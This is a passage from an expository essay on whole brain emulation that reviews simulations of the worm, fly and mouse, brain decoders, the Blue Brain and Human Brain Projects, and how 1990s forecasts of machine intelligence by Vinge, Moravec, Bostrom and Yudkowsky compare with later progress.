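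One response is to simulate every mechanism that might matter. Under the delay formula, the extra computing would add little delay. But each added mechanism also requires measurements, possibly in every cell, and no formula predicts when those will be available. Proving a mechanism irrelevant would therefore save a project a great deal of work.

Edelman's remark about signals that never repeat suggests a way to check part of the copy. The copied part needs to match the original only as closely as the original matches itself from one occasion to the next. Shadlen and Newsome's neuron fired an average of 12.8 times in a tenth of a second, with a standard deviation of about three. A simulated version that fired 11 or 15 times on one trial would be acceptable, but one that regularly fired 30 times would not.

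This test does not specify whether to compare spike counts or spike patterns. A simulation that produced 11100 whenever the real neuron produced 10101 would pass a test based on counts and fail one based on patterns. The right test depends on whether the receiving neurons respond differently to the two patterns, which experimenters can find out by stimulating those neurons with both. They do not need to know whether the spikes have to do with a bus or a grandmother. So someone building an emulation has to answer the physiologists' question about timing, at least for each type of connection, but can leave most of Horgan's unanswered.

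Errors too small to notice in one cell might add up across billions of cells, and the surest way to find out is to test whether the whole copy behaves like the original. For a human brain, that test is possible only once the copy is finished, which is too late to be much use. This is one reason to start with animals whose entire nervous systems are small enough to model.

An engineer who knew what each brain region did could check the regions separately, but in the early 2000s that was not possible even for the primary visual cortex, or V1, the part of the cortex that physiologists had studied most closely. Bruno Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* describes the standard model of a V1 neuron, in which the cell filters the image for a particular pattern, adjusts the result for the activity of neighbouring cells, and converts it into a firing rate. Olshausen and David Field based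 the 85 per cent on a rough calculation, published in full in 2005. Physiologists had recorded from a biased sample that represented perhaps 40 per cent of the cells, and for those cells the standard model accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 to 16 per cent, which leaves about 85 per cent unexplained.

This was a serious problem for reverse engineering, more than forty years after Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings. Predictions have improved since. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and his colleagues used artificial neural networks to predict how V1 neurons in macaques respond to natural images, and accounted for about half of the variation that a perfect model could have explained. One of the best of these networks had been trained only to recognize objects in photographs. It has millions of adjustable numbers and is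 not much easier to understand than the cortex, so researchers' predictions of V1 have improved faster than their explanations of it.

### Reading signals without a general code

Brain decoders have followed the same course. This software turns recorded brain activity into useful output, such as words or cursor movements. In 2004 Horgan found that the few paralysed people who could command a computer through implanted chips did so slowly and unreliably. The most successful neural implant, the cochlear implant, worked in the opposite direction, sending crude electrical signals to the nerve from the ear. More than 50,000 people had one. Many neuroscientists had expected these implants to work poorly, but some deaf people could use them to talk on the telephone because their brains learned to interpret the signals.

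By 2024 decoders were far better. Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex of a man whose speech was almost unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. As he tried to talk, software measured the spiking activity at each electrode every 20 milliseconds. A neural network turned these measurements into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model chose the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The system got 97.5 per cent of the words right.

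The language model accounts for some of this success, since it can correct a doubtful sound by predicting what a person would plausibly say. In 2025 the same laboratory turned the man's brain signals directly into a synthetic voice, with a delay of a few hundredths of a second and no language model to correct the result. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of the words. Movement decoders have improved too. Also in 2025, Matthew Willsey and colleagues reported that a paralysed man had flown a virtual drone through an obstacle course by trying to move his fingers. The decoder tracked three groups of fingers separately.

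None of these teams had a general theory of the neural code. They recorded neural signals while a person attempted known words or movements, and trained a program to match the signals to the attempts. The speech decoder used activity summed over 20 milliseconds, so a rate code with short counting periods is enough for this purpose. This does not show that the neurons ignore finer timing, since a decoder may succeed with only part of the information.

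Engineers also have to adjust decoders for the changes that Edelman described. They fit each decoder to a single user and recalibrate it as the signals drift. The brain also adapts. When Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh tied down a monkey's arm, the animal learned to control a robot arm with an entirely different set of neural signals.

Bruce McNaughton, a neuroscientist at the University of Arizona, gave Horgan the most pessimistic forecast about reading minds. He had found that the hippocampal neurons of a rat fire in the same patterns each time it runs a familiar maze, and often again while it sleeps. The same maze produced different patterns in different rats, and in one rat the pattern changed if he moved the maze to another room. When Horgan asked about a dictionary for human memories, McNaughton said, "Don't count on it in the 21st century, or even in the 22nd." He thought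 that at best someone might compile an imperfect dictionary for a single person by recording all their neurons for years, along with everything they did and reported thinking.

In 2025, Erin Kunz and her colleagues at Stanford came closer to mind reading than that forecast might suggest. They decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. To protect private thoughts, one version of the system started only when the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". The researchers could train the decoder because they knew which words the volunteers were imagining, but nobody can label a memory in this way if its owner has not thought about it in years.

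Although an emulation would not need the labels, it would require data from far more of the brain. The electrodes in the Davis experiment picked up signals from at most a few hundred neurons, which is enough to recover a sentence but provides almost no information about the other 100 billion.

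## What simulations of real nervous systems have shown

Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's nervous system in 1986 and of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and modellers have tried to run both on computers. These animals have so few neurons that computing power is hardly an obstacle, so the attempts are a good test of whether people who expected brain emulation within decades underestimated the biology.

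### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007 neuroscientists, microscopists and computer specialists, Merkle and Hanson among them, met in Oxford to work out what copying a brain would involve. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussion into a roadmap with four tasks:

1. Scanning. Technicians cut a preserved brain into thin slices and photograph them at a resolution of about five nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres.
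2. Translation. Software traces the cells, finds the synapses and gives each part the numbers that a model needs, such as the strength of a synapse.
3. Simulation. A computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.
4. Validation. Researchers test whether the model behaves as the original did.

An emulation in this sense has to produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

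Sandberg and Bostrom thought that knowing the brain's parts and how each affects its neighbours would be enough to emulate it, even without understanding the whole. This depended on the brain having what they called scale separation, a level below which the details no longer matter, which is found in digital circuits but not in turbulent fluids. Bell had denied that the brain has such a level, and Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible without one.

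Most of the workshop's participants guessed that an emulation would need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each level and extrapolated to find when it would be available:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | Date on the ordinary-computer trend | Date on the supercomputer trend |
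|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | Also the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

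The figure for a spiking network is probably a mistake, because they assumed 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times a second with ten operations per update, which makes 10¹⁹ operations a second. They also labelled all the dates as being for a $1 million machine, but the supercomputer dates fit the largest machines of any price. With that correction, the forecast was good. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, three years later than forecast. Ten thousand of the graphics cards that Nvidia began selling in 2025 would match that speed for about $20 million.

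Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if simulating the brain at the level of electrophysiology was detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of small mammals a decade or two earlier. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They thought the most likely limits were computing power and funding for industrial-scale scanning.

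### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The usual form, a hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues took about fifteen years to map them. They sliced worms, photographed the slices under an electron microscope, and traced each fibre from print to print with coloured pens, because their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough to do it. The map they published in 1986 combined data from several animals. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, where two cells connect electrically.

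A map of this kind records where neuron A touches neuron B. To simulate the connection, a modeller also needs to know whether A excites or inhibits B, how strongly and how fast, and how B responds to the signal, none of which the photographs show. Even if each of the 302 neurons either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them, there would be 2³⁰², or about 10⁹¹, ways to assign the signs, without counting differences in strength. Biologists have since identified most of the transmitters, but a transmitter's effect depends on the receptor it binds to.

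Measuring these properties directly is slow. To record the voltage in a worm neuron, an experimenter has to glue the animal down, cut it open and attach a pipette to a cell a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Many of the cells do not spike, and their voltages rise and fall smoothly, so the usual threshold model of a neuron does not fit them. Sandberg and Bostrom noted the lack of electrophysiological data in 2008 and suggested that snails or flies might be easier.

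In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton measured how signals travel in the worm. They activated one neuron at a time with light and watched the others respond, which gave them results for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also affect each other by releasing chemicals that spread outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings of peptides and receptors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes these peptides. Randi's measurements support Thagard's position much more strongly than anything he could cite in 2002, because they show chemical signals changing the output of a circuit whose wiring is fully known.

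Volunteers and scientists started OpenWorm in 2011 to simulate the whole worm. Its software connects model neurons to a model body that can make basic crawling movements. For many ion channels, the modellers had to use measurements from other species. In the version published in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back. David Dalrymple, who started another worm project called Nemaload, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still unsolved in 2020, but Nemaload ended in 2013.

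The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. The team checked five of the neurons against recordings from real cells and modelled the rest by analogy. They then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated roughly as it is in living worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was still wrong by nearly 0.3. Because the team tuned the connections to produce this match, it is weak evidence that the conn strengths are right. The model also leaves out real worms' ability to learn which smells mean food.

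Another approach ignores the wiring and trains a neural network to predict the worm's brain activity. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms, and their networks predicted activity about twenty time steps (about fourteen seconds) ahead. They estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take about thirty times as much data.

Torsten Wiesel told John Horgan in the 1990s that scientists still did not understand how the worm *C. elegans* works. Forty years after researchers mapped its nervous system, nobody has emulated it. This counts strongly against forecasts that treated scanning a brain as most of the work of emulating it.

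### The fly

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of a female's brain with more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells through electron-microscope images, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model that looks very crude. Every neuron in the model follows the same rules. It adds up its inputs, leaks some of its voltage, and fires at a fixed threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, and its sign is positive or negative depending on the transmitter, which other researchers had predicted from the images. Shiu's team adjusted only the constant, choosing it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per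 cent of its maximum rate.

They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies, mostly involving feeding and antenna cleaning. The model's predictions were correct in 91 per cent of 164 tests. The model also indicated that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

This result is the best evidence so far that an emulator can leave out much of the biology. Shiu's team predicted which neurons drive a behaviour from the wiring and one adjustable number, although Bell thought that no level of the brain could be separated from the molecules below it. But the tests were lenient. They did not require the model to match the timing of spikes, and the team chose circuits that biologists already understood well. Many real neurons fire all the time, but those in the model are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a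 resting cell has no effect. The model also leaves out gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, say that nobody has yet built a fly brain model with realistic resting activity.

Flies may also be unusually easy to simulate. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains vary little between individuals and that the wiring largely determines what a circuit does, whereas in the mammalian cortex more depends on learning. For example, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass, and its connections shift activity around the ring as the fly turns. A method that works on such a circuit could fail on one where experience has set the strengths of the synapses.

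Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found a way to estimate some of the missing properties. They built a simulated network of about 45,000 fly visual neurons from partial wiring maps, then trained it to detect movement in film clips. During training, the computer adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type. Cells in the trained network came to prefer particular directions of motion, as the corresponding cells do in real flies. When the researchers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the connections, the network performed worse. They could estimate the missing properties only because they knew that the circuit detects motion, whereas Kurzweil had hoped that a brain could be copied without understanding its function.

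In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms itself under the control of a model with 139,255 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) calls it the first animal with "a working digital brain". The connections in the model never change, so it can't form a memory. For that reason alone, it isn't an emulation by the criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues, who require connections that grow, weaken and disappear, as well as interacting neuromodulators and neurons with separate compartments. Nexithon also says the fly's behaviour is 91 per cent accurate. Shiu's tests, which involved no simulated body, produced the same figure, so it is doubtful that anyone measured it on the walking fly.

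Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces a brain. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network, with none of a fly's wiring, to control a detailed model of a fly's body. The model walked and flew like a real fly, even making rapid turns. Someone watching only the body could not tell whether its controller was based on a real brain.

A larger map followed in September 2026, covering about 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the project took ten years, and correcting the tracing alone took 44 person-years. Commands to the legs and wings pass through the nerve cord, so with this map modellers no longer have to guess how the brain connects to the body.

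Within two days a graduate student at Georgia Tech, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a simulated fly flying in the video game Minecraft. Others soon had the connectome playing Doom, as TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes. Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, enjoyed the stunts but wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". He looked at the code behind as many of the demonstrations as he could and found that most did not complete the loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The creator of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it could play only the one song it had learned, and the fly made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, and that program could have produced the behavior with almost any wiring beneath it.

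### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped more than a small fraction of it. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, containing roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. While the mouse was alive, the team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that region over fourteen sessions in which the mouse watched films. They could therefore compare what a cell had responded to with what it was connected to, which neither the original worm map nor FlyWire allows.

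The map is less finished than the fly's. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of its axons. Many fibres enter the block from elsewhere in the brain, so the map shows where they end but not which cells they belong to. Like all electron-microscope maps, it contains little information about receptors and ion channels.

The model that best predicted this tissue's activity did not use the map. Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, along with data on where each mouse was looking and how fast it was running. The network could predict how neurons would respond to new films, and its artificial neurons came to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, like the neurons Hubel and Wiesel had studied in cats. The model is a simulation by the 2008 roadmap's definition, because it matches the outputs without reproducing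 their causes.

At the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, Yazan Billeh and colleagues modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They set the strengths of connections from laboratory measurements, then adjusted them until the firing rates resembled those in living mice. Some of the model's predictions about wiring turned out to be correct. But other researchers later found that it did not reproduce the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. They had to change the connections and add feedback from other areas to correct this, which suggests that a model can have realistic firing rates without reproducing the mechanisms that cause them in the brain.

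### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 and tried to model the brain without a complete map of its connections. He argued that biologists would never measure every connection, so modellers should learn the rules of brain anatomy from a limited number of measurements and use those rules to fill in the rest. In a 2009 talk, he said that his team could build a human brain within ten years.

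To simulate a piece of rat cortex, the team placed neurons of 60 shapes at the densities anatomists had reported. They adjusted the ion channels in each neuron until it responded to current as real cells do in a dish. Then they put synapses wherever an axon came close enough to a dendrite, and removed most of them until the numbers matched counts from real tissue. The 2015 version had about 31,000 neurons, and one published in 2024 had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its spontaneous activity was similar to that of a living brain, and it reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments.

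The French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the Blue Brain project had invented its wiring, which was only one of many connectomes that would fit the same statistical averages. Evidence from real tissue supports him. In 2015 Narayanan Kasthuri, Jeff Lichtman and colleagues mapped a tiny piece of mouse cortex and found that an axon's closeness to a dendrite did not predict whether the two would connect. Blue Brain also used data loosely in places. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the team simulated whisker movement to test a region that does not process whisker signals.

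A model can match a brain's activity even if its parts are wrong, as Eve Marder's group showed in 2004 with a model of the neurons that control the lobster's stomach. The model had only three types of cell, and the group ran more than 20 million versions of it, each with a different combination of connection strengths and ion channels. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different settings. A model of 4.2 million neurons has far more settings, so it could match a brain's activity by accident in many more ways.

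Markram harshly criticized simulations that left out the biology. When IBM researchers announced in 2009 that they had simulated as many neurons as a cat's cortex contains, he called it a hoax because they had modeled each neuron as a simple point. His critics thought his own models, though much more detailed, were also large without being known to be correct.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's next plan, the Human Brain Project, to receive about a billion euros over ten years. In July 2014 more than a hundred neuroscientists published an open letter threatening to boycott it, and several hundred others signed. They objected to how the project was managed and to its leaders' decision to drop research on cognition from its core. Peter Dayan, who directed a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called the goal of a large-scale simulation of the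 human brain "radically premature". A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project replaced its leadership and focused on brain atlases, software and shared computing. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million and had not produced a simulated human brain.

Defenders could fairly say that the project left useful tools, and that trying to build a model is a good way to discover which measurements are missing, but neither point supports the forecast that made the project famous. Dayan and many of the other signatories objected to starting with the largest model, not to modeling the brain on computers, which they did for a living.

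### Nicolelis and the "not computable" brain

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, went much further. In February 2013, a few weeks after the European decision, MIT Technology Review quoted him as saying that the brain is "not computable" and that no engineering could reproduce it. He dismissed Kurzweil's singularity as hot air. He argued that the brain's most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells, and he compared it to the stock market, which nobody can compute in advance. Nicolelis had good credentials for this argument, since his laboratory had taught monkeys to move robot arms with signals from their cortex.

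The comparison confuses unpredictability with uncomputability. A system is unpredictable in this sense if small errors grow quickly, and uncomputable if no step-by-step procedure can work out what it does, even from exact information. The weather is unpredictable beyond a couple of weeks, but computers simulate it every day.

If a brain and its copy start with a difference of one part in a million, and the difference doubles every ten milliseconds, they will be doing visibly different things after twenty doublings, or a fifth of a second. Measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only ten doublings, or a tenth of a second. Nicolelis is therefore right that no emulation could predict a brain's exact spikes for long.

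But an emulation does not have to reproduce the original brain's exact behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom had addressed this objection five years earlier in a footnote, noting that even three neurons can behave chaotically. They proposed counting a copy as successful if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that it behaves in a way the original might have.

In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel developed a stronger version of this objection. They argued that the brain computes partly with continuous electromagnetic fields that involve the whole brain at once, and that no digital machine can reproduce this. If such fields matter, a model would have to include them, and the models described so far do not. But physicists can write equations for electromagnetic fields, and computers routinely solve them to whatever accuracy an engineer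 needs. To show that the brain is uncomputable, Nicolelis and Cicurel would have to identify a process in it that no such approximation can capture, and nobody has found one. Sandberg and Bostrom listed computability among their assumptions and suggested testing it by emulating small animals. The failures to simulate the worm are not evidence against computability, because the modellers lacked measurements they would have needed under any theory.

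### Which obstacle held the work back

Computing power has mattered less than almost anyone expected, and the harder hardware problem is now memory and the speed of the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern AI chip can supply. But the simulation also needs one or two terabytes of memory, and no chip has more than 288 gigabytes, so at least four to eight chips would have to share the work and constantly exchange signals. With the same amount of computation per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, only slightly more than Kurzweil and Bostrom had estimated in the 1990s.

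Teams have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. A Chinese project called the Digital Twin Brain simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its wiring came from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. Each cube holds about two million neurons on average, and the scans don't show how these connect to one another. The model therefore has hardly any of the information that distinguishes one brain from another. After fitting, its activity correlated at 0.75 with that of a real cortex in a scanner, measured at the scale of these cubes rather than individual cells.

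Scanning remains a huge obstacle for mammals. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When researchers released the map in 2024, they had fully corrected 104 of its neurons. It would take about 30,000 electron microscopes ten years to scan an entire human brain. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

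That fall means the price has halved about every five years, much more slowly than computers have improved. At this rate, the price for a human brain would not reach $8.6 billion until the late 2070s. But scanning is a problem that money and automation can solve, and the average probably understates the current pace, because software that corrects its own tracing errors has improved sharply in the last few years.

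The unknown properties of cells are a more stubborn obstacle, because they can remain unknown after scanning is done, as they have in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues call the shortage of such data a more fundamental limit than hardware. No one has yet recorded from 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in the worm. In a living mouse, light scatters too much for microscopes to see individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres, so most of the brain is out of reach. Anyone emulating a mouse or human brain will have to deduce how each cell behaves from its shape, its connections and perhaps its proteins, and nobody can do that reliably.

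Researchers hope to learn how to predict a brain's activity from its wiring by studying small animals in which they can measure both. Young zebrafish are good candidates because their brains are transparent and have only about 100,000 neurons. One team has recorded around 70,000 of these neurons in a single fish, about once a second for two hours, and is mapping the same fish's wiring. If a model built from the wiring can predict the recordings, its rules might also work for brains in which nobody can make such recordings.

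The forecasters were therefore right about computers but misjudged what would be difficult. Merkle thought in 1989 that a complete analysis of the human brain's connections was a few decades away, and 37 years later biologists have done it for a fly. Kurzweil said in 2002 that researchers would finish reverse engineering the brain within thirty years, and six years remain. Sandberg and Bostrom did better in 2008, when they asked whether a synapse's function could be read from its image and warned that money does little to close gaps in understanding faster. But they still ranked computing power and funding as the most likely obstacles.

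Of the critics, Horgan has held up best on this point. In 2013 he complained that neuroscientists did not know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out. Twelve years later, Zanichelli and colleagues, who want emulation to succeed, describe almost the same problem as a central unresolved question. Thagard was right that chemical signals outside the synapses change what a circuit does, though they have proved hard to measure rather than computationally demanding. The fly model is evidence against the broader claim that only a simulation at the molecular level will work.

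The slow progress is weaker evidence about what is possible in the long run, because so few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world are directly pursuing brain emulation. In 2023, a group led by Gal Haspel proposed making thousands of hours of recordings to establish how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, but nobody has yet paid for this work.

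## Forecasts of machine intelligence that did not rely on copying a brain

Several well-known forecasters of the 1990s expected machine intelligence to come from better programs, learning, AI that redesigns itself, or people working closely with computers. These approaches don't require knowing how the cells of a nervous system respond to signals. A worm's wiring diagram doesn't show this, which is the main reason nobody has emulated the animal. But these forecasters all used the brain to estimate how powerful the computers would have to be, and some of the neuroscientific objections applied to those estimates.

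### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would be able to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, saw four ways this might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence.
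- People and computers become so closely connected that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge's list of possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence does not include copying a brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline for a forecast about "the next thirty years" moves each time someone repeats it.

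Vinge suspected that intelligence amplification, his term for the close partnership of people and computers, would be much easier than AI. It starts from minds that already work, so nobody has to find out what a human mind is before building one. He saw the ignorance of the brain that critics cited against AI as a reason to try another route as well.

Three of his routes depend on better computers, and for these he used the brain as a measure. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers matched the brain's power. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought the hardware would have to be substantially more powerful than a brain by the time the software worked.

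Vinge also reported an early version of the argument about dendrites. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others conjectured that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

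The fastest computer of mid-1993, made by the same company, performed about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The pessimists at the workshop expected to need ten orders of magnitude more, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is within a factor of four of what it would take to run Beniaguev's seven-layer network, one of the most demanding later models of a neuron, for every neuron in the brain.

By the delay formula, making up ten orders of magnitude takes 33 doublings, or 33 to 66 years. Vinge thought that if the gap were that large, the singularity might never happen. He argued that chips were becoming too complicated to design without more and more automation, and that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s without intelligent machines to do the work. This is a good objection to the formula, which treats the doubling time as independent of everything else. Ordinary design software turned out to be good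 enough to keep chips improving, though more slowly.

### Programs that learn

Moravec wanted programs to match what nervous tissue does rather than how it works. He had noticed that programmers wrote less of the program themselves as computers became faster. The best vision programs were carefully handmade at 1 MIPS, but programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable parameters that automatic learning set them better than an overworked programmer could.

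Software for reading printed text had followed this course. In the late 1980s, on 10-MIPS machines, it used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Ten times the computing power allowed programs to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest programs learned everything that way. Speech recognition was similar. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II learned to detect words using hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

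Moravec also expected that, although each animal has to learn for itself, manufacturers would train a program once, on a computer perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, and copy the result into every robot they sold. Companies now produce AI models in much the same way. His 10¹⁴ instructions per second is therefore the speed needed to run a program that has already been trained. A training computer 1,000 times as powerful would execute about 3 × 10²⁴ instructions in a year.

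In his 1998 paper, Bostrom also proposed that a network with cameras, microphones and robot limbs could learn as a child does, given a suitable learning rule and initial structure. He doubted that sceptics would be persuaded by projects such as CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb.

Bostrom worried most about the initial structure, because evolution might have given each mental ability its own complicated circuitry. He thought the evidence was against this. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can take over another's function, programmers don't have to reproduce every specialized region. Bostrom acknowledged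 exceptions such as the hippocampus, whose loss leaves a person unable to learn new facts.

Bostrom made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial structure by about 2012. He expected engineers to take the brain's basic principles from neuroscience, though he did not think they would have to model the brain realistically. This is a mild form of reverse engineering, so Horgan's complaint that neuroscientists had no such principles to offer applied to Bostrom's date.

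Bostrom addressed dendrites and chemistry in a note. He thought that allowing for the exact timing of a neuron's inputs might raise his upper estimate tenfold, which would add three to five years. He wrote that neurotransmitter levels were crucial to a working brain but contained very little information compared with the pattern of synapses. Kurzweil later gave much the same answer about hormones.

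Bostrom was wrong about backpropagation, a learning rule that compares a network's output with the right answer and works backwards, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. He thought it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand artificial neurons, and that outside specialized tasks nobody could supply the right answers. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used backpropagation to train AlexNet, a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons that was much better than its rivals at labelling photographs. Later designers trained networks to predict the next word in ordinary text, which supplied a huge number of right answers. Bostrom had guessed the year of the breakthrough correctly, but it came from a method he considered biologically unrealistic, and neuroscientists still don't agree on the brain's own learning rules.

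He was less confident about dates than his paper's reputation suggests. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he wrote that the exact estimate of the brain's computing power hardly mattered, because computers would almost certainly reach it well before 2050. He thought the time needed for the software was much harder to estimate, and that this uncertainty was equally a reason to doubt people who were sure AI would fail.

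### Yudkowsky's self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, was seventeen when he posted an essay on the singularity in 1996. A later version, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, begins by asking what happens to the two-year doubling of computer speed once AIs are doing the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

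2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power would be infinite unless physical limits stopped it.

The calculation assumes that thinking is the only part of research that takes time. If six months of the initial two-year doubling time go into building factories and making chips, and faster thinking cannot shorten this, successive doublings take 24, 15 and 10.5 months, approaching six months. Growth becomes very fast but never infinite. Neither version involves neurons, but both start with an AI that can already do research.

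*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed that programmers build a "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a person, which would redesign itself and then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He meant these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts, because he feared that nanotechnology would produce weapons capable of wiping out humanity. He expected early versions to be useful to programmers, since humans have senses for light and sound but none for computer code. AI has since become very useful to programmers.

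In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". Evolution can't make a change that helps only in combination with other changes, but a human designer can plan several at once. An AI's designers could therefore choose designs evolution would never have reached.

Yudkowsky was nearly as worried as the neuroscientists about leaving something out. Evidence from patients with brain damage suggested that the brain area specialized for recognizing faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so a designer of AI who omitted it as unnecessary might lose more than face recognition. Yudkowsky thought that designers should simplify the human mind only with "a healthy dose of anxiety". Unlike someone emulating a brain, however, a designer who knows what a part does can replace it with something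 simpler.

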